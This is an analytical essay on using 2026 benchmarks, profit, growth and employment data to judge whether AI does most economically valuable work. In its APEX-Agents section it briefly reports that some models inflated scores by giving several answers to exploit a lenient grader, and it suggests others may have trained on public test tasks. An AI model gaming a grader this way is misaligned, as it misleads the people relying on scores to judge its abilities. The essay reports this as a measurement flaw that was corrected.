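- If the hard tasks fall at random, it can do 11% of jobs.
- If it can reach 98% of the tasks in half of the jobs and 62% in the other half, it can do 41%.
- If all the hard tasks are in one fifth of the jobs, it can do the other 80%.

The more the hard tasks cluster, the more jobs the system covers, and the less it affects the people in the rest.

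There is some evidence from one benchmark that a model's successes cluster on particular tasks. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models that attempted each banking, consulting and legal task four times. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, passed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Its pass rate on a single attempt was at most 68.6%, the top score at the time. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed all four attempts on no more than 22% of them (0.686⁴). So it could reliably do some tasks and usually failed at others. These results don't directly measure how difficulty varies across occupations, although GDPval's win rates also varied a lot by occupation in 2025.

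### Averages and weakest links

Averaging scores across tasks lets a strong result on one task make up for a weak result on another, which isn't possible in many jobs. If a surgeon does nine steps of an operation perfectly and botches the tenth, a score of 90% overstates how well the operation went.

Economists describe such work with weak-link models, in which the worst or scarcest task limits output. One of them is the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It multiplies together the quality of each step. If nine steps are at 100% and one is at 20%, the average quality is 92%, but the output is worth only 20% of its full value.

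Most work is somewhere between the two extremes. For a job with two equally important tasks, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be how much of each gets done. A common formula for output is

Y = (½ · *x*₁^ρ + ½ · *x*₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ describes how well one task can stand in for the other. Start with 10 units of each, so that output is also 10. Then let AI take over the first task while people go on doing 10 units of the second.

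| How the tasks combine | Output if AI does 100 units of the first task | Output if AI does an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|
| One can replace the other (ρ = 1) | 55 | Unlimited |
| Each partly depends on the other (ρ = −1) | 18 | 20 |
| The scarcer one sets the limit (ρ → −∞) | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, AI does half of the job as well and as fast as possible, but output doesn't rise at all. Anyone who thinks most jobs are like this has a good reason to prefer a threshold based on whole jobs, because AI could do a large share of tasks with little effect on output.

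The row that applies depends partly on whether customers can use the parts of the work separately. Mann mentioned customer-service software that resolved 82% of requests without a person. Each resolved request is useful even if the other 18% go to staff, so an average is a fair measure. An average wouldn't be a fair measure for a building's plans, since nobody can build from 82% of them.

People who worry about jobs reply that partial automation still replaces labour. The last row assumes that the people who used to do the first task now do nothing. If they move to the second task instead, they can double it to 20 units, which doubles total output. Or the employer can keep output at 10 and dismiss half the workers. The weak link guarantees that some people keep their jobs, but the number of jobs can still fall.

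If AI takes over a share *a* of the hours, and customers then buy *D* times as much as before, the staff needed, as a fraction of the old number, is

(1 − *a*) · *D*

To keep everybody employed, demand has to double if AI takes over half of the hours, and grow fivefold if it takes over 80%. Demand can grow that much if prices fall far enough, but this seems unlikely for tax returns. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also models AI displacing workers as it automates a growing share of cognitive work, so that they have to look for jobs in other occupations.

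A level meant to warn of job losses should measure work in hours or wages. Whole jobs are the better unit for a claim that AI can replace a worker without anyone else doing the remaining tasks.

### When the work itself changes

Testers also have to decide whether to measure AI's share of the work done in a fixed year or of the work done today. Suppose people worked 100 hours in 2025, AI has since taken over 60 of them, and people have moved on to 60 hours of new work that AI can't do. AI now does 60% of the 2025 work, 37.5% of all the work done today (60 of 160 hours, counting AI's work at the hours it would take a person), and none of the work people are still paid to do.

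The third measure could stay near zero no matter how good AI becomes, because each task drops off the list once AI takes it over, as the basic chart-making task did in Epoch's test.

Mann gave a real example in the same interview. He said that Claude was writing about 95% of the code, but that another way to put it was "we write 10x more code or 20x more code". Suppose programmers used to write 1,000 lines a week. If the total is now 20,000 lines, the 5% that people write is still 1,000 lines. If it is 10,000, people write 500. AI does 95% of today's coding on either figure, yet people write at least half as many lines as they did before. (A line of code isn't a constant unit of work, so this is only a rough guide.)

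Changing prices make the problem worse for a test that weights tasks by what they cost. Suppose two tasks each cost $50 in 2025, and AI then learns to do the first for $1 while people still do the second for $50. AI does half of the work at 2025 prices but 2% at the new prices ($1 out of $51), and that share would fall further if AI got cheaper. Pay for the remaining human work can change too. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that transformative AI will change what human expertise is worth, not simply eliminate jobs, and that it is very hard to know which occupations will do well.

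A fixed basket of 2025 work at 2025 wages avoids most of this. The measured share can't fall merely because AI has become cheap, and two people testing the same system in different years could get the same answer. But a system that masters the work of 2025 might be much less useful for the work of 2035. The fixed basket still seems better for a threshold in a contract or law, which has to mean the same thing years later. Testers could also publish a second score for current work.

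### Five tests against a 50% threshold

The table gives the best scores from the main tests in 2026 and compares each with a threshold of half.

| Test | Best score | System and date | What the percentage counts | At least 50%? | A share of work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 84.9% | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Comparisons in which experts rate the AI's work as good as a professional's, or better | Yes | No |
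| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 82.4% | Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Tasks that meet the whole rubric on one attempt | Yes | Of its own tasks in three professions |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Projects a client would accept | No | Of its own freelance projects |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 65% | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Requirements met, averaged over 11 tasks | Yes | No |
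| GDPx | 12.0% | Claude Opus 5.5, at launch in November 2026 | Score on tasks chosen partly for being hard | No | No |

Three tests pass and two fail. This conflict comes from the tests themselves, since any threshold from 42% to 65% would give the same five results. At 90%, all five fail.

Three of the rows don't measure a share of work. GDPval's figure is a rate of wins and ties against one professional's work. Epoch's figure includes credit for unfinished work, and would be 0% if it counted only the tasks that Hong and colleagues passed. GDPx deliberately excludes much ordinary work. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx on 26 November, so the best score is probably above 12.0% by now. To reach 50%, though, it would need to have more than quadrupled within the month.

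The other two rows do count finished pieces of work, but their results also differ. The Remote Labor Index has much more design and video work, and its graders judge the whole project instead of checking a list of facts. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* similarly attributed the gap between GDPval and the index in 2025 to the content and context of the tasks.

The APEX-Agents score, reported in Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, also depends on how reliable the system has to be. Even GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model in September, passed only 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. With 240 tasks, the margin of error is about six points, so the true rate might not be above half. Mercor had by then changed the test so much that the 30% from February isn't a fair starting point. Some models had been raising their scores by giving several answers when a task called for one, because the old grader only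 checked whether the right answer was present. The new grader gives no credit for this. Bennett and colleagues also rewrote unclear tasks and improved the tools, and they say the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

GDPval's pass looks safer at 50% than it would at 70%. Mercor ran models on the public GDPval tasks and on a version that it had extended with tasks of its own:

| Model | Public tasks | Extended version | Drop |
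|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 23 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27 points |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 84.9%, because they aren't OpenAI's official win-or-tie rates. All five models score above 70% on the public tasks and between 50% and 70% on the extended version. The added tasks may be harder. But Fable 5 ranked last of the five on the public tasks and first on the extended version, as one would expect if some of the other models had trained on the public tasks or very similar ones. Mercor sells training data and custom tests, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are becoming less reliable.

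The date of a score matters most for the Remote Labor Index. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best agents were still completing less than 5% of projects by mid-2026, and that this figure had barely changed since the index launched. By November, the best score was more than eight times as high.

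## Whether scores show up in jobs, revenue and output

In November 2026 the best AI system completed 41% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and US unemployment was 4.0%. If AI can do that much paid work, it seems odd that so few people have lost their jobs to it. Some people conclude that AGI's arrival should be judged by outcomes such as profit, growth or employment instead of test scores.

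Timing explains only part of the mismatch. The index's best score was just 15.8% in July, and few employers could have reorganised their work in four months. But GPT-5.2 had already matched or beaten professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons by December 2025.

### A hundred billion dollars of profit

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a financial test of AGI in 2023. They didn't publish the agreement, so what outsiders know comes from the news site The Information, which described documents that OpenAI had given investors. According to its account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this test was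 in addition to wording much like the Charter's, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

A contract needs a test that accountants can check, and they can add up profits more easily than they can define "most economically valuable work". But the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to forecast what a system could earn. If the contract had required profits already made, no system could have qualified for years, because OpenAI didn't expect at the time to make its first annual profit until 2029.

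Profit also depends on competition, so equally capable systems can pass or fail the test. Suppose AI does work each year that people would charge $1 trillion to do. If one company sells it at a tenth of that price and spends half of the revenue on running costs, it earns $50 billion a year and passes the test in two years. If five companies sell systems just as good and undercut each other until the price only covers their costs, none of them ever passes.

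Revenue is a poor measure of AI's share of work for a similar reason. The workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of their work at 1% of the human cost, its developers would collect only $3 billion.

The profit test now has little practical effect. Fortune (2025) reported that the October 2025 deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reach AGI. Willison concludes that the April 2026 agreement ended the clause.

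### Ten per cent growth

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested a broader test in early 2025. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, he called companies' own announcements of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." In the same answer he mentioned 7%, and inflation-adjusted growth of 5% in developed countries, so he probably meant a large jump rather than an exact threshold. He had a commercial reason to prefer a demanding test, because at that time Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI were declared.

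The best argument for a growth test is that it would be very hard to pass by training on the questions. It also reflects what the benchmarks leave out, including the time people spend explaining tasks, checking results and fixing mistakes. An AI that writes excellent reports nobody needs would score well on GDPval but add little to economic growth.

AI has not yet produced a visible rise in global economic growth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, cites World Bank figures of 3.2% annual global growth from 2010 to 2019 and 2.9% from 2023 to 2025.

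Growth depends on how fast people adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so the same system could pass or fail Nadella's test. Suppose a system could eventually raise the world's output by 60%, and growth without it would be 2.9% a year. Growth would average about 6% if businesses took 15 years to put the system to full use, which would fail the test, and about 13% if they took five years, which would pass.

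Spending on AI can also raise growth before AI does any useful work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Imported chips don't add to US output, but buildings and American-made equipment do.

A jump to 10% growth would be strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy, provided the growth came from using AI and not from building data centres. The lack of a jump is much weaker evidence that AI can't do the work.

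### US jobs in late 2026

The 4.0% unemployment rate may not reflect job losses caused by AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. The official rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, including any who lost their jobs to AI. But a workforce can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement.

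In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. There is no sign of such a rise so far, but the five years don't end until 2030.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with 1.6 million layoffs of all kinds in September 2026. The count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include jobs that AI never took over, since a company can blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or cut staff to pay for AI.

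The number of job cuts blamed on AI seems to be a poor measure of AI's abilities. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI systems improved over those months, so something else must have changed, such as business conditions or the reasons companies gave for cuts.

Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. These jobs reflect companies' spending on AI rather than the work AI does for them, and they end when the buildings are finished.

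There is more evidence that AI has reduced hiring than that it has caused layoffs. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Young people seem to have been affected most. An August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, cited in Faisal's *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (2026), estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level.

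AI's effect on US employment is still small. As of June, Goldman Sachs estimated from its model that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month, while US employers hire more than five million people a month. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact on the US labour market.

Researchers have also checked whether measures of what AI can do predict which workers have trouble finding or keeping work. Anthropic introduced one called observed exposure, which measures the work people already use Claude for. According to TechInformed, Anthropic's study found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative evidence of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25. Goldman Sachs found weaker job growth and higher unemployment in industries that use more AI,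 but computing and publishing are among the heaviest users and may have had problems unrelated to AI.

So far, a high score for an occupation's tasks has been a poor predictor of unemployment among its workers, and perhaps a slightly better predictor of whether beginners get hired.

### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic has probably reorganised around AI about as far as any company has. In the company's October study of its staff, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 employees' agents were working six hours for every hour a person worked. While agents were spreading, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*).

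An hour of agent time and an hour of human time don't represent the same amount of work, so six hours out of seven, or 86%, doesn't show that agents do "most" of the company's work. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, explains that three agents running side by side for an hour count as three hours. If all three try the same repair and the engineer keeps one version, two of those hours produced nothing she used. Hours can also understate the agents' share, because an agent may do in an hour what would take a person a day.

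Engineers also submitted about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. The adopters added much more code, and coworkers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than people's. This is fairly good evidence that agents raised the amount of usable code, but it doesn't show by how much, because engineers who expected to benefit may have adopted agents first. Five times as many changes also may not be worth five times as much to customers.

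Anthropic may employ more junior technical staff than before while offering them a much smaller share of its new jobs. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, another Chinese account, notes that the company tripled in size in a year and added technical jobs. Juniors fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff. If that staff had grown from 100 people to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42.

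AI seems to be part of the reason. In an April survey, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had cut hiring because of it. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the engineer Lorin Hochstein suggests that juniors lost out because they mostly carry out well-defined tasks, which managers now think agents can do, while the company still relies on senior staff for judgement. This fits the benchmarks, where AI does best on tasks that somebody has already specified.

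People still limit what the agents can achieve. About 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a week, which is more than the 168 hours a week contains.

Anthropic sells the agents it studied. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) cites a Guardian report that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study, because Anthropic was expected to go public soon. Anthropic's staff are also unusually skilled with AI and under pressure to use it for everything. The results are stronger evidence that such changes can happen than that they will happen at other companies.

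### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the tests overstate what AI can do, partly because developers sometimes train models to do well on them. If this were the main reason, even companies that used AI heavily would get little from it. Anthropic's experience is evidence against this for software, but not for most other work.

Hong and colleagues put more weight on the acceptance bar. If a person still has to check and fix AI's work on a task, rising scores might have little effect for years, until the work is good enough for employers to hand the task over to AI.

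The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that as the core task in a job shrinks, the supervision and checking around it grow. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a report that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. That would fit Narayanan's view, but people with more to do may also be more likely to use AI.

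A third possibility is that AI is good enough to do much more work than it does now, but companies are slow to reorganise. Nadella told Patel that the real obstacle was changing how people work. His example was forecasting, which companies used to do by sending faxes and memos from office to office. To get the full benefit of spreadsheets and email, they had to change that process as well as give everyone a computer. The companies Anthropic interviewed likewise found that the most valuable uses of AI often required them to reorganise jobs. Only a quarter of US workplaces use AI.

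Some of the delay may be permanent. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. Goldman Sachs expects a recession to overcome much of this reluctance to cut staff. Clerical and other routine jobs disappeared in steps during past recessions and didn't come back.

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

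| Main reason for the gap | Freelance work of the kinds AI passes | Companies that reorganise around AI | If models stopped improving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests overstate ability | Clients hire as before | Gain little | Effects stay small |
| Work falls below the acceptance bar | Clients pay people to finish AI drafts | Gain until checking takes up people's time | Effects soon level off |
| Companies reorganise slowly | Clients hire fewer people early on | Gain a lot | Effects keep growing for years |

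### What freelance markets could show

Freelance work is a particularly good place to look, because a client who buys one animation can give the brief to an AI system instead of a freelancer without reorganising a department. If AI passed most of the Remote Labor Index's projects in some category but clients kept hiring freelancers for the same work at the same prices, slow reorganisation would be a poor explanation. The test would probably overstate what AI can do for clients, unless most of them hadn't yet tried using AI for this work.

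Researchers could compare the number and price of jobs before and after a strong model comes out, both for the kinds of project AI passes, such as sound effects, and for those it fails, such as transcribing music. They would need the number of jobs because the average price can rise even as AI takes work. Suppose clients post 600 simple jobs a month at $100 and 400 complex ones at $500, and AI then takes half of the simple jobs. If prices don't change, the average price of the remaining jobs rises from $260 to about $329, although there are 300 fewer of them.

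| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | 1,000 | 700 |
| Average price | $260 | $329 |
| Total spending | $260,000 | $230,000 |

The average price rises by 26% even though freelancers have lost 30% of the jobs. Someone who looked only at prices might conclude that demand for freelancers had increased.

Prices could also fall because freelancers use AI themselves and pass on some of the savings. The number of jobs might then rise, and clients would still be paying people. To distinguish this from AI replacing freelancers, researchers would have to ask clients whether they hired a freelancer or used AI instead, and check job descriptions for requests to fix AI-made work.

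The index would also need more projects for this purpose, because it has only about ten per category. If AI passed four out of ten in a category, its true pass rate there could be from about 17% to 69%.

Anthropic has used freelance job postings to estimate the value of the tasks people give Claude Code. The estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% over seven months. This suggests that people are handing over more valuable work, but not that they would otherwise have hired a freelancer, since some would have done the task themselves or not at all.
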